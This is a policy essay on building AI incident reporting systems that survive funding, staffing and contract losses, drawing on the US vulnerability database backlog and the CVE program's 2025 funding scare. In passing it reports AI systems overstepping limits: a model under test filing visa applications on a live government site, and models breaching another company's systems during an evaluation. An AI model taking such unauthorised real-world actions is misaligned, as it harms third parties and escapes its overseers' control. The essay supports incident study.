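# Designing AI incident response that still works when state capacity erodes

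## What an AI incident system does and how it can lose capacity

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm. A near miss is an event that did no harm but foreseeably could have. AI incident response means learning about these events, recording and analyzing them, warning others, and coordinating a remedy. Companies, nonprofits and government agencies each do some of this work. The government's share depends on state capacity, which is its practical ability to do a task given its money, staff, skill, legal authority and leadership.

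AI incident reporting is a young field. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found that by July 2025 only China and the European Union had adopted mandatory reporting for general-purpose AI. California and New York have since passed their own laws. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that in October 2026 a White House task force assigned an official to design a federal process, days after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. Voluntary initiatives still do most of the reporting, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026).

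### One failure, seven functions

Suppose a county water utility uses an AI agent, a system that takes actions by itself, to set chemical doses. A software vendor sells the agent, which runs on a general-purpose model from a large AI developer. After the developer updates the model, the agent starts to misread one kind of sensor. One night it orders several times the normal dose of chlorine. An operator notices and shuts off the pump by hand, and nobody falls ill. Two weeks later the same thing happens in another state, at a utility with no one on shift, and forty people get sick.

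Intake comes first, because the operator needs somewhere to send a report and someone there to read it. The vendor, the developer, a government agency or a nonprofit database could all do this. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which 81% of consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. If utilities behave like consumers, the operator calls the vendor, and the report may go no further. An operator who wanted to report it elsewhere would have to choose among many channels. *FLARE-AI* (2026) lists reporting forms and frameworks from, among others, the nonprofit MITRE, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the OECD (an organization of mostly wealthy democracies) and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. The US Coast Guard's National Response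 Center spares people this choice in its own field by taking reports at a single point of contact and routing each one to the right agency. Intake needs a well-known address, people to read what arrives, and a threshold that keeps out trivial reports. It is needed even where monitoring is automated. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

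Identification means giving one event one name, so when word of the second utility arrives, somebody has to decide whether it concerns the same event. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) explains that the database's editors keep reports separate from incidents. They would file a news story, a lawsuit and a regulator's notice about the forty illnesses under one incident number. A separate event with the same system, a similar cause and similar harm is a "variant", and the second utility's case would probably be one. But editors would have to know that the two systems were the same, which they might not if the vendor sells its agent under two brand names. The OECD's monitor gathers news articles and uses a language model to group related events. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* warns that articles appearing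 more than four days after an event are likely to be recorded as a separate event. Almost any organization could assign names, but getting the vendor, the developer and both utilities to use the same one is harder, because it takes wide acceptance and a register that keeps running.

A third utility can't judge from a name alone whether it is in danger. Enrichment adds analysis of how severe the problem is, what caused it, and which products and model versions it affects. Agency analysts, database editors or the vendor's own engineers could do this, but they need technical skill and information that companies often hold internally. They also need to agree on what to ask. Sidhu and colleagues compare three reporting frameworks and attribute their differences to a lack of consensus about what incident reports are for. The European Commission wants serial numbers and software versions, Georgetown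 University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology wants detailed technical documentation, and the OECD puts more weight on the setting in which people use the system.

The next step is to warn all the vendor's other customers with an advisory, a published notice that describes a problem and how to respond to it. It could come from the vendor, a government agency, or an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), a membership body through which organizations in one sector exchange threat information. Whoever sends it needs a current contact list and a reputation that makes recipients act. There is good recent evidence that warnings matter. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI researchers ran a security evaluation without enough safeguards, and their models compromised the systems of another AI company. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that developers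 then quickly found similar incidents at other firms, which nobody had discovered or disclosed before.

Only the developer can roll back the model. The vendor can disable automatic dosing, the utilities can go to manual control, and health officials can tell residents not to drink the water. Coordinated response means getting all of them to act in a sensible order. A government agency is the obvious convener, though a developer or an ISAC could try. The convener needs staff on call, a plan, and either the power to give orders or enough trust to do without it. US planning for this is at an early stage. The 2025 AI Action Plan told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to help bring AI into the standards and equipment of incident response teams. In a May 2026 presentation, *AI Incident Management*, NIST officials Raunak and Cihon (2026) were still asking whether existing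 guidance was sufficient.

Investigation takes longer, since it has to establish why the update broke the sensor reading and why no test caught it. An investigator needs the agent's activity logs, a history of changes to its permissions, and records of who approved what. Independence also matters. Wei and Heim point to the US National Transportation Safety Board, which gets more cooperation because it has no regulatory power and lets outside experts and parties take part. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* argues that current AI rules do not reliably produce similar investigations. Its example appears to be the same OpenAI episode, the breach of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. The companies' limited, voluntary investigations yielded concrete lessons but left important questions open.

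All six functions depend on people being willing to share information, and legal protection can make them more willing. The utility may fear a lawsuit, the vendor may fear that its report will be used in court, and two vendors comparing notes may worry about antitrust law. A legislature can remove those fears by statute, and an agency can reduce them by promising not to use reports for enforcement. The standard model is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs because it does not regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and the Federal Aviation Administration, with certain exceptions, cannot use them against anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. The railroad regulator set up a similar program, also under NASA, but only 23 of 800 US railroad companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective.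 Protection seems to help a great deal where an industry already wants to take part, and perhaps much less elsewhere.

### What counts as an incident

Whether the first utility's scare enters a register depends on how the register defines an incident. The OECD paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to health, the running of critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The paper classifies events that "could plausibly lead" to such harm, including near misses, as AI hazards. The AI Incident Database, by contrast, defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated.

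So the forty illnesses are an incident under both definitions. The night the operator shut off the pump is an incident for the database but only a hazard for the OECD. Atherton and McGregor count an event as a near harm when something outside the system prevented the damage, as the operator did that night. If the agent had detected its own error and stopped, they would usually leave the event out, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed. The OECD's hazard category is broader and includes circumstances as well as events, so a known defect that has not yet caused water to be misdosed could qualify.

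What counts as an incident strongly affects how much capacity a system needs. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm, and another estimate that near misses may happen up to 300 times as often as harmful events. If AI resembles medicine here, which they leave open, a register of harms alone would miss most of the available warnings, but one that accepted near misses would need the staff to read them. Statutes define incidents in still other ways.

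### Wei and Heim's framework

The seven functions describe what an incident system does. Wei and Heim offer seven dimensions for describing how a reporting system is set up. They drew these from the AI governance literature and from incident reporting in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power, pesticides and rail.

| Dimension | Options | What it settles in the water case |
|---|---|---|
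| Policy goal | Safety learning, or accountability for harm | Whether the report leads toward a fix or a penalty |
| Actors submitting and receiving reports | Users, victims, third parties, companies, their employees, governments | Whether the night operator may file, and with whom |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights, security | Whether a dosing error shares a channel with a hacked model |
| Level of risk materialization | Hazard, situation, near miss, harm event | Whether the first utility's scare qualifies |
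| Enforcement of reporting | Voluntary or mandatory | Whether the vendor may stay silent |
| Anonymity of reporters | Open, confidential, anonymous | Who learns the operator's name |
| Post-reporting actions | Information sharing, disclosure, audit, regulatory action | Whether other utilities ever hear of it |

"Hazard" has a narrower meaning here than in the OECD's usage. The faulty update is a hazard while it is on the developer's servers, and it becomes a "situation" once a utility runs it.

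The choices constrain each other. Systems that aim at both learning and accountability are rare, because a company that expects a fine will not volunteer its mistakes. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that a government wanting both may need separate systems. The choice of operator also involves a tradeoff. A regulator can act on what it learns, but it may prefer not to solicit reports that make it look bad. An agency without regulatory power wins trust more easily but cannot compel companies to do anything. The framework does not address where the operator's money, staff and legal authority come from, or what happens to the system if it loses them.

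### How capacity is lost

*Presidential Control and Administrative Capacity* (Bednar, 2025) distinguishes a president's control over an agency from the agency's capacity, which requires a well-managed team with expertise and experience. *Structural Deregulation* (Freeman and Jacobs, 2021) describes how presidents can deliberately reduce an agency's capacity by targeting its staffing, leadership, resources, expertise and reputation. An agency can also lose capacity without anyone intending it. For incident response, it helps to separate six kinds of loss because they disable different functions and call for different repairs.

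The most obvious way for an incident system to lose capacity is to lose funding. When a legislature cuts a budget or an administration freezes a grant, the work that takes the most staff hours becomes hard to sustain. A manager who is short of money would probably keep intake open and cut back on enrichment and investigation, because callers notice an unanswered phone sooner than an unwritten analysis. A system can also lose capacity when a contract with the outside organization that does the work expires and nobody renews it, even though the money may still be there. Dependence on an outside organization is easy to overlook. The OECD's monitor gets its news from a single supplier, Event Registry, and would lose its present intake if that arrangement ended, whatever the state of the OECD's budget.

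An agency can lose staff even if its budget is intact. Freeman and Jacobs (2025), in *President Trump's Campaign of 'Structural Deregulation'*, cite reports that 65,000 US federal workers accepted an offer to resign within weeks of its announcement. Lost staff are harder to restore than lost funding, which Congress can return with one vote, because experienced analysts take with them knowledge such as which engineer to call at a vendor. Leadership can also fail while the rest of the agency still works, either because a post is vacant or because leaders change too often to make lasting decisions. When the president fired members of the National Labor Relations Board and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in early 2025, both bodies lost the quorum they needed for most of their formal work. An incident agency in that position might still collect reports but be unable to approve an advisory.

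Legal authority can expire too, when a statute carries an end date and the legislature lets it pass. The agency still has its staff and servers, but companies' lawyers may advise them to stop sharing information, so legal protection fails first and intake soon after. Finally, political priorities can shift, and officials can leave the agency intact but redirect it to other work. Freeman and Jacobs distinguish ordinary policy change from attacks on capacity. The two are legally distinct, but the result may look the same to the operator at the water utility. Wei and Heim note that the 2023 US executive order on AI had separate provisions for safety and for rights, while the incident response recommendation in the 2025 AI Action Plan appeared to concern mostly security. On a strict reading, that plan would not have covered the water agent's failure, because nobody attacked the agent. Raunak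 and Cihon have since proposed covering harm from misuse and malfunction, possibly limited to national security and public safety.

A seventh pressure is that reports can grow faster than a stable budget, even if the office loses no staff. For example, an office might receive 1,000 records a month and have just enough analysts to analyze them. If it loses a quarter of its analysts, it finishes only 750 a month and has a backlog of 3,000 unanalyzed records after a year. If it keeps every analyst but arrivals rise to 1,250 a month, the backlog is the same. An outsider who sees only the backlog can't distinguish the two cases and may well blame budget cuts for both. Counting finished records would distinguish them, because output falls when staff leave and holds steady when volume rises. Rehiring fixes a staff loss, but an office already at full strength needs a bigger budget, faster methods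 or a narrower intake.

The length of a queue can mislead in other ways. The AI Incident Database built up a backlog in its first two years partly because its definition of an incident excluded submissions about risks that had not yet produced an event, according to *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022). A queue can also shrink because people no longer trust the office or see any result and have stopped reporting, as some railroads did. Published handling records would often show why a queue had grown or shrunk. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes them among its criteria for judging incident reporting, alongside the existence of an official channel.

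### Why cybersecurity is only an analogy

The US cybersecurity system has performed most of these functions for years, and four parts have recently come under this kind of strain: the federal database that adds detail to records of software flaws, the program that assigns those flaws ID numbers, the information-sharing center for states and localities, and CISA. They are the closest available evidence of how incident response holds up when capacity erodes. The analogy is imperfect because software flaws are easier to name and reproduce than many AI failures.

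A typical software flaw sits in specific lines of code in a specific version. A second researcher can usually reproduce it with the same input, the flaw gets a public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) identifier, and the vendor ships a patch. The water agent, however, might misread one sensor value in ten thousand, depending on what else was in its instructions that night, and engineers who replay the log might get a correct dose. Wei and Heim likewise say that AI safety failures are probabilistic and harder to fix in the model itself than security problems, which can be patched. The comparison with software flaws fits some AI incidents better than others. Raunak and Cihon plan to update existing cybersecurity practice to cover attacks on AI systems, but to make separate recommendations for misuse and malfunction.

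The cyber cases should therefore be most informative about money, contracts, leadership and law, since a contract ends in the same way whatever the register records. They are a weaker guide to identification and enrichment, because each AI record may take more expert time and losing the same number of analysts could therefore do more damage. Automation may offset this by reducing the expert time needed. The OECD's monitor already uses language models to sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day, summarize each one it keeps and assign its severity, though the OECD does not independently verify the news reports it draws on.

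## The backlog at the US National Vulnerability Database

The US government does most of its enrichment of software flaw records at the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST has run since 2005. NVD analysts add detail to the bare records that the CVE program publishes. In February 2024 this analysis almost stopped. Intake and identification continued, so records kept arriving with almost nobody to analyze them, and by the end of 2025 more than 27,000 were waiting. The fullest account of what went wrong is *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database*, which the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General published in May 2026.

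### What the database adds to a record

According to *On NVD Users' Attitudes, Experiences, Hopes and Hurdles* (Wunder, Corona and colleagues, 2024), a CVE record needs only an identifier, a brief description that names the affected product and version, and links to further information. The software's maker often writes the record, acting as a numbering authority, an organization allowed to assign CVE identifiers within an agreed scope. The NVD copies each new record automatically within about an hour, and NIST's analysts then carry out the first four activities in the table below. CISA has run a parallel program since May 2024.

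| Activity | What a user learns | NIST | CISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity score (CVSS) | How serious the flaw is, from 0 to 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Cause (CWE) | The type of mistake, such as improper input validation | Yes | Yes |
| Product statement (CPE) | Exactly which products and versions have the flaw | Yes | Only until December 2024 |
| References | Where to find patches and advisories | Yes | Yes |
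| Urgency category (SSVC) | How soon to act | No | Yes |

The product statement lets machines use the record. Suppose a hospital keeps an inventory of its software, and a scanning tool compares the inventory with the NVD every night. A person reading a description could recognize the hospital's scheduling program under a slightly different name, but the scanner needs the standardized name and version range. If nobody has written them, the scanner may find no match, in which case the hospital gets no warning and no sign that one is missing.

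Product statements also take analysts the most time. The inspector general estimates that they and the severity scores account for about 80% of enrichment time. NIST alone maintains the dictionary of standard product names. If a product is not in it, an analyst has to add it, and outside organizations can propose entries only by email. Product statements contained errors even before 2024. Wunder and colleagues cite a check of NVD entries for 12 versions of Google Chrome, in which a quarter of the versions were wrong.

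Security teams still depend on the database. In the 30 days before April 7, 2026, NIST counted an average of about 300,000 visitors and 22 terabytes of downloads a day. Wunder and colleagues interviewed seven practitioners and surveyed 71, and found that many consulted it almost daily, partly to decide what to fix first. Some scanning programs took all their information from it. *Two Months In* (Bos, 2026) reports that FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for federal use, has a rule telling providers to use NIST's severity score.

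### How the analysis stopped

The NVD's analysts are contractors, and NIST gets nearly all of them from one company. In January 2021 a larger firm bought that company. NIST had awarded the work under an authority limited to small businesses, so the acquisition made the contractor ineligible to compete for the renewal. NIST's managers knew this by July 2022, about 19 months before the contract expired in February 2024, but they did not have a new contract in place until May.

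The database was losing funding at the same time. CISA provided about half of the NVD's funding in fiscal year 2023, nearly $3.8 million, through an annual agreement. It did not renew that support for fiscal year 2024. The inspector general found that the division chief in charge of the NVD was unwilling to ask for more money, citing other priorities. NIST's leadership transferred extra funds for a new contract only after enrichment had nearly stopped for more than a month.

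Users learned little of this. On April 12, 2024, more than 50 cybersecurity professionals wrote to Congress and the Commerce Secretary to complain about the lack of information. Two weeks later, on its status page, *National Vulnerability Database*, NIST attributed the backlog to growing amounts of software and "a change in interagency support", without mentioning that the contract had lapsed.

The new contract did not restore the old capacity right away, because the new analysts needed months of training. NIST did not have a fully trained team until November, so a three-month gap in the contract disrupted normal work for about nine months. An AI incident office that relied on contractors would face the same delay, and perhaps a longer one if its analysts had to learn to read model logs as well as fill in a standard form.

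### The backlog equation

A simple equation tracks the queue from one month to the next:

*next backlog = current backlog + arrivals − records processed*

In May 2024 NIST announced that it would clear the backlog by the end of September. About 13,000 records were waiting at the start of June, so NIST had four months. It needed to work off 3,250 old records a month and keep up with new ones as well. The inspector general calculated that this required about 6,200 records a month, which implies that some 2,950 new ones were arriving:

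*13,000 + (4 × 2,950) − (4 × 6,200) = 0*

NIST had never come close to that rate. Through the end of 2025, it did not process more than 5,000 records in any month. The inspectors estimated that a fully trained team with no other duties could have processed about 5,300 a month. At that pace, about 3,600 records would have remained at the end of September, and NIST would have cleared the backlog around mid-November. But the team was still in training, and NIST had assigned some analysts to other tasks, such as answering emails from users. From June to September, it processed fewer records than it received.

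The backlog passed 27,000 records by the end of 2025, having grown by about 14,000 in 19 months, or roughly 740 a month on average. The monthly shortfall was modest, but it never closed for long enough to reduce the backlog. In May 2024, NIST could have calculated from figures it already had that it would not clear the backlog by September. The inspectors found no internal plan for meeting that date. NIST conceded in November 2024 that its estimate had been "optimistic", but it had not set a new one by the end of 2025.

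### Urgent records and inconsistent scores

NIST could still do its job despite the backlog if it handled the most dangerous flaws first, and it said it was doing so. The inspector general tested that claim on CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, a list of flaws that attackers are already using. The test covered the 226 flaws that CISA added between February 2024 and December 2025 and that NIST had not analyzed beforehand. Inspectors allowed NIST one weekday to enrich each flaw, and NIST missed that deadline for 34% of them, or about 77.

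The result is less serious than it looks. The inspectors chose the one-day standard themselves, because NIST had told its analysts which records to put first but not how quickly to finish them. Federal civilian agencies have two weeks to fix a flaw in the catalog, so a record enriched on the third day would count as late but still leave them most of that time. NIST also reported in November 2024 that it had dealt with every exploited flaw in the backlog. Its triage seems to have succeeded in covering these flaws but done less well on speed, for which NIST could have set a deadline at no cost.

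In a second test, the inspectors checked the severity scores. They drew a random sample of 72 flaws and divided them among three of their own cybersecurity specialists, so that two people scored each flaw independently. Of the 69 flaws they completed, the two scorers produced identical results for only eight, or 12%. A trial with an AI model gave similarly inconsistent results. The inspector general concluded that scores depend heavily on who assigns them, and that NIST should stop recalculating a score when someone else has already supplied one.

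This was a very strict test. A CVSS score comes from eight separate judgments, such as whether an attacker needs an account on the system, and the inspectors counted a match only when all eight were the same. If two people agreed on each judgment 76% of the time, and the judgments were independent, they would match on all eight only about 11% of the time. NIST grades outside scorers less strictly, one judgment at a time. In NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulnCheck* (2026), which compares NIST's scores with those of the security company VulnCheck, 281 of 320 judgments matched, or 88%.

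NIST also pointed out that its analysts get several months of training and that it double-checks every score. The people in the test were the inspectors' own staff, so the test didn't measure how consistent NIST's analysts are. It does show that scoring leaves a lot to judgment, which could support either the inspectors or NIST. NIST's reason for scoring flaws itself was that one trained team, scoring everything the same way, makes flaws from different vendors easier to compare. But with 27,000 records waiting, a second opinion on a flaw's severity was probably less useful than a first statement of which products it affected.

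### What CISA's parallel program was worth

In May 2024, while the NVD was short of analysts, CISA started its own enrichment program, Vulnrichment. CISA invited NIST to announce the program jointly, but NIST did not. The two agencies then worked on the same stream of records without coordinating. By December 2025, the inspector general had counted at least 21,000 cases in which both had done the same activity on the same flaw, and estimated that NIST had wasted about $200,000.

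The estimated $200,000 comes to less than $10 per duplicated activity, and to under 2% of what the NVD would have received over the same 20 months at its 2023 funding level. The estimate leaves out overhead and CISA's spending, so the full cost of running two programs was higher. Still, $200,000 would have been a low price if the overlap had given the country a working backup for the NVD.

From July 2024 the NVD's web pages displayed CISA's severity scores and causes, so a user who opened an unprocessed record could often see how serious the flaw was. NIST still counted these records as unprocessed, so the backlog figures did not reflect this improvement. NIST's internal system required analysts to fill in every field before publishing a record, and it could not show which agency a field came from. NIST did not want to present CISA's work as its own, and it did not finish changing the system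 and the process until March 2025. In November 2024 it also said that the outside data came in a format it could not import efficiently. Agreeing in advance on a common format and a field for the source might have saved most of a year.

Users who lost NIST's severity scores could often find others, but they had no similar substitute for its statements of which products a vulnerability affects. By August 2025, nearly 80% of the organizations in the CVE program were already including severity scores with their records. CISA wrote product statements at first, but stopped in December 2024, partly because they took so long, and NIST became the only federal source. For AI incidents, the equivalent would be a list of which products run a faulty model. Several organizations could probably judge that a chlorine overdose is severe, but far fewer could identify the other utilities that had bought the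 same agent under a different brand name.

The two programs also used the same contractor. CISA had its own budget and way of publishing, so its program could survive a lapse in NIST's contract or funding. But if the contractor had failed, or lost its eligibility as its predecessor did, both programs could have stopped at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

The inspector general recommended that the agencies coordinate to avoid duplicate work, and NIST agreed. ITIF's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for Growing Cyber Risks* (2026), a think tank's response to the findings, also listed better coordination between agencies among its priorities. The agencies could coordinate and still keep a backup by dividing the records between them, with each able to take over the other's share. That would end the double scoring and keep two trained teams, preferably employed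 by different companies.

### NIST's objections

NIST accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, but its lawyers rejected the report as unfair and incomplete. Much of their objection was that the inspectors had ignored laws that require NIST to run a clearinghouse of security information and to assign severity metrics to flaws in open-source software. In their view, NIST could not legally stop scoring these flaws, and it was CISA that had duplicated NIST's work.

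The inspector general added some of the statutes to the final version but did not change the conclusion. None of these statutes names the NVD, and they generally do not tell NIST how to run it. NIST's technical comments weaken the lawyers' argument, because in them NIST concedes that the mandate may not require a separate score for every flaw. The exchange shows that NIST had to piece together its duty to run the NVD from several general laws, and that no statute set a standard of service that Congress or users could hold it to.

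The objection about money is stronger. NIST said that its budget for laboratory programs fell by about $20 million between fiscal years 2023 and 2024, and that the division running the NVD had in fact asked for more money. The division received one-time sums of $2.285 million in 2024 and $2 million in 2025, which replaced about 60% and 53% of CISA's last contribution, respectively. Neither side dates the requests, so the division chief may have held back before the lapse and asked afterward. Either way, one-time money is a poor basis for a contract that has to run for years.

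NIST also blamed timing, because the lapse coincided with the spread of AI and a surge in reported flaws. That explains little about early 2024, because analysts had generally kept up with new records before the lapse, and the queue shot up when they stopped working. It explains what came later much better.

### Contract, money, management and volume

Annual output indicates that NIST had lost capacity in 2024, whereas in 2025 it worked faster than ever and still fell behind. Announcing a new policy in April, NIST (2026) said that it had enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, so the previous high was about 29,000. Bos puts the increase over 2024 at 130%, which implies that NIST finished only about 18,000 records in 2024. The tracking site CVE.ICU, cited in *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026), counted 48,150 new records in 2025, about 6,000 more than NIST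 finished.

These figures show roughly when the 27,000 records waiting at the end of 2025 built up. About 13,000 had accumulated by June 2024, nearly all because work had stopped. Another 8,000 or so were added in the rest of 2024, while NIST trained the new team. The last 6,000 came in 2025, when NIST processed more records than in any earlier year but new ones arrived even faster. The second and third numbers could be off by a couple of thousand, because they combine counts from different sources.

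The stoppage had two causes that are hard to separate, a procurement failure and a shortage of money. The old contractor would have been ineligible even with full funding, and NIST would still have been missing half its money if it had promptly held a competition for the contract. The shortage seems to have prolonged the gap, since NIST awarded the contract only after its leadership had found extra funds. Managers had known about the procurement problem since 2022 and could have prevented it more easily than the shortage, because they could not make CISA pay.

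Poor management also helps explain why the damage lasted. NIST had no strategic plan for the NVD and was slow to use CISA's data. From at least March to July 2025, its public dashboard showed wrong figures for two measures of the queue. The inspector general surveyed the people who had signed the 2024 letter, and 75% of those who replied said they relied on the database less than before. Because they had already signed a public complaint, their answers probably overstate the loss of trust among ordinary users. Even so, 80% agreed that the NVD provided data they could not get elsewhere.

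Better management could only have delayed a backlog. On November 13, 2026, VulnCheck reported that the year's new CVE records had passed 100,000. That is more than twice the 2025 total and well over twice the most NIST has ever enriched in a year. If NIST had replaced the contractor on time, it would have avoided most of the 2024 losses and might have gained a year or two before volume overwhelmed it.

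The original failure happened in 2024, a year before the federal staff cuts, because a contract expired on a known date and a partner agency stopped paying. Nobody set out to weaken the NVD, which NIST called a key piece of the nation's cybersecurity infrastructure throughout. An AI incident office could also have a contract expire or lose a partner agency's funding, even under a government that fully supports its work.

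### Enriching only some records

On April 15, 2026, less than two weeks after the date of the inspector general's draft, NIST stopped trying to enrich every vulnerability. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," NIST's Harold Booth told a conference that day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). The database still lists every CVE record, but analysts now enrich only those that meet certain criteria, giving priority to categories such as critical software and flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting. NIST labels the rest "lowest priority", and users can request enrichment by email. NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score where the numbering authority had supplied one.

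NIST then removed thousands of records from the queue without processing them, by moving every waiting record published before March 1, 2026, into a category called "Not Scheduled". The length of the queue after April therefore can't be compared with the length before, and a fair measure of the new policy is how many new records NIST analyzes.

Bos counted the records for the first two months, from April 15 to June 15. His company sells CVE enrichment, so he has an interest in finding gaps, but his counts are specific enough for others to check. The CVE program published 13,441 valid records in that period. NIST selected 8,342 of them (62%) and had analyzed 6,759 by the end of the period, about half of all new records. Almost exactly half had a product statement. Only 2,645 (20%) had a severity score from NIST, which is a problem for cloud providers that must use it under their rules.

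The median time to analysis fell from more than ten days in January to just under four in May and two in June, but most of the improvement came before the policy began, as the median was already below four days in March. The figures also include only finished records, which makes analysis look faster than it was, especially in June, because a record published that month could count only if NIST had analyzed it within days.

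Even the selected records arrived faster than NIST enriched them. After two months, 1,583 were still waiting, though some had been public for only a few days. Volume has since grown a great deal. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reported a forecast for the year's total in June. By mid-November the actual total had far exceeded it, and the year was averaging more than 9,000 new records a month. If NIST still selected 62% of them, it would have to enrich nearly 6,000 a month, but in its best month through 2025 it enriched fewer than 5,000.

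Enriching a narrower selection of records might be enough. Some of the growth comes from organizations cataloging old flaws, and the forecasters cited by Help Net Security expected the number that needs urgent attention to stay flat. But VulnCheck told reporters, as Cornelißen relates, that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has held steady at about 1.4%, so the number exploited has doubled along with the total. In either case, the urgent records are a small fraction of the total, and NIST could enrich all of them with the analysts it has. However, NIST must choose which records to enrich before it has analyzed them, and a flaw in an obscure product can look unimportant until somebody works out what else contains the same code.

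The other way to reduce the backlog is to process each record faster. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the 2026 surge to people searching code with AI, and NIST hopes that AI can help with the analysis too. It is building an enrichment tool called V-etalon, according to NIST's *Shaping the NVD for the Future*, and is revising the product-naming standard. In August it asked the public 30 questions about how to modernize the database (Poireault 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). NIST also planned a September 2026 webinar to present early results from an AI agent that helps with enrichment.

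*VDB Woes* (Jericho, 2026), a practitioner's account, describes the two biggest hurdles for any vulnerability database as the time analysis takes and the fact that the work never ends. Automation targets both, and severity scores and causes look like the easiest parts to automate. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model can predict these scores and causes from a flaw's text description alone. The test does not cover product statements, which take analysts the longest and have no other federal source. It also uses the NVD's past enrichment as its answer key, and since April NIST's analysts have been adding severity scores to only a fifth of new records.

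## How the numbering of software flaws nearly lost its funding in 2025

In April 2025, the CVE program, which supplies the NVD's records, came within about a day of losing the contract that pays for it. The government extended the contract in time, so users lost nothing. But the near loss forced the people who run the program to explain what would have stopped, and it prompted several organizations to work on backups.

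### How a flaw gets its number

When a researcher reports a flaw in Windows to Microsoft, the company can assign the CVE identifier itself because it is a numbering authority for its own products. It may take the number from a block it reserved in advance. The security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2025) gives the example of CVE-2024-43573, a Windows bug that Microsoft fixed in 2024. The middle part is a year, and the last part distinguishes the flaw from others with the same year. When Microsoft is ready to disclose the flaw, it publishes a record under the flaw's number on the program's public list. Security teams, scanning tools and the NVD then all use the same number.

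Microsoft was one of more than 530 numbering authorities in August 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). Others include software companies, national response teams and platforms that pay researchers for finding bugs. Organizations called "roots" oversee the numbering authorities by recruiting and training them, settling disputes and enforcing the program's rules. Roots include Google, Red Hat and Japan's national response team. Only MITRE and CISA are top-level roots, which set policy for all the others.

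MITRE also does most of the program's central work. It runs the website and, as secretariat, organizes board meetings, drafts rule changes and handles applications from would-be numbering authorities. It is also the numbering authority of last resort, so a researcher who finds a flaw in a product that no other authority covers can ask MITRE for a number. CISA sponsors the program by paying MITRE under a contract. A board of 21 full members and three liaisons, mostly from US companies, gives advice and direction, but MITRE makes the final decisions.

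By 2025, hundreds of organizations could assign numbers, but nearly all of them depended on MITRE to publish the records. The CVE Program calls a number "reserved but public" when it appears in an advisory before its record reaches the list. Normally this happens only occasionally, when one numbering authority is late with a record. If MITRE had stopped adding records, every new number would have stayed in that state. Microsoft could still have printed a number in its own advisory, but the NVD would have had no record to copy and many scanners would have had nothing to match. A researcher who found a flaw in a small company's product might have had nowhere to get a number.

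### April 15 and 16, 2025

On Tuesday, April 15, MITRE vice president Yosry Barsoum warned the board in a leaked letter that "the current contracting pathway" for running CVE and several related programs would expire the next day. MITRE told KrebsOnSecurity that the website would stay up but would get no new records after April 16. According to CADE's *CISA extends MITRE's CVE program for 11 months*, the site would eventually have gone offline, while past records would have remained available on GitHub, a code-sharing service.

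CISA extended the contract late that night, MeriTalk reported. It exercised an option, a clause that lets the government prolong a contract on terms both sides have already agreed. This kept the program going for another 11 months, until March 2026.

CISA signed the extension on Tuesday night, but most users did not find out until Wednesday. By 11 a.m., KrebsOnSecurity was reporting the launch of the CVE Foundation, a nonprofit that board members had created to continue the program without relying on a single government. Shortly before noon, CISA confirmed the extension to The Stack, which reported it in *CVE Board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis*. The foundation's public launch came too late to have prompted the extension, but the leaked letter and the outcry that followed may have done so. That afternoon, MITRE said the government had found "incremental funding" to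 keep the programs running.

It is unclear how much money was at stake. KrebsOnSecurity found an award of about $40 million the previous year, while CADE puts the contract at $57.8 million. The two figures may measure different things, such as the money awarded so far and the total with every option included. Both include money for related work, such as the catalog of common types of software weakness, as well as for the CVE list.

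Unlike NIST in 2024, CISA didn't need to find a new contractor, because the option was already in the contract. CISA has since blamed an internal contracting review for the delay, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*. If so, the program nearly stopped because approval was late, even though CISA could have paid. The review may have been connected to the deep cuts CISA was facing at the time, since an agency under that pressure has reason to review its contracts. Several people close to the program also told KrebsOnSecurity that its budget had previously been unresolved until the last minute, so the main difference in 2025 may have been that the public heard about it.

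This was much easier to fix than the NVD's contractor lapse, because CISA needed only one signature and MITRE's team was still in place the next morning. A contract option doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it on time, but it makes a late decision much less harmful.

### A contract that board members cannot read

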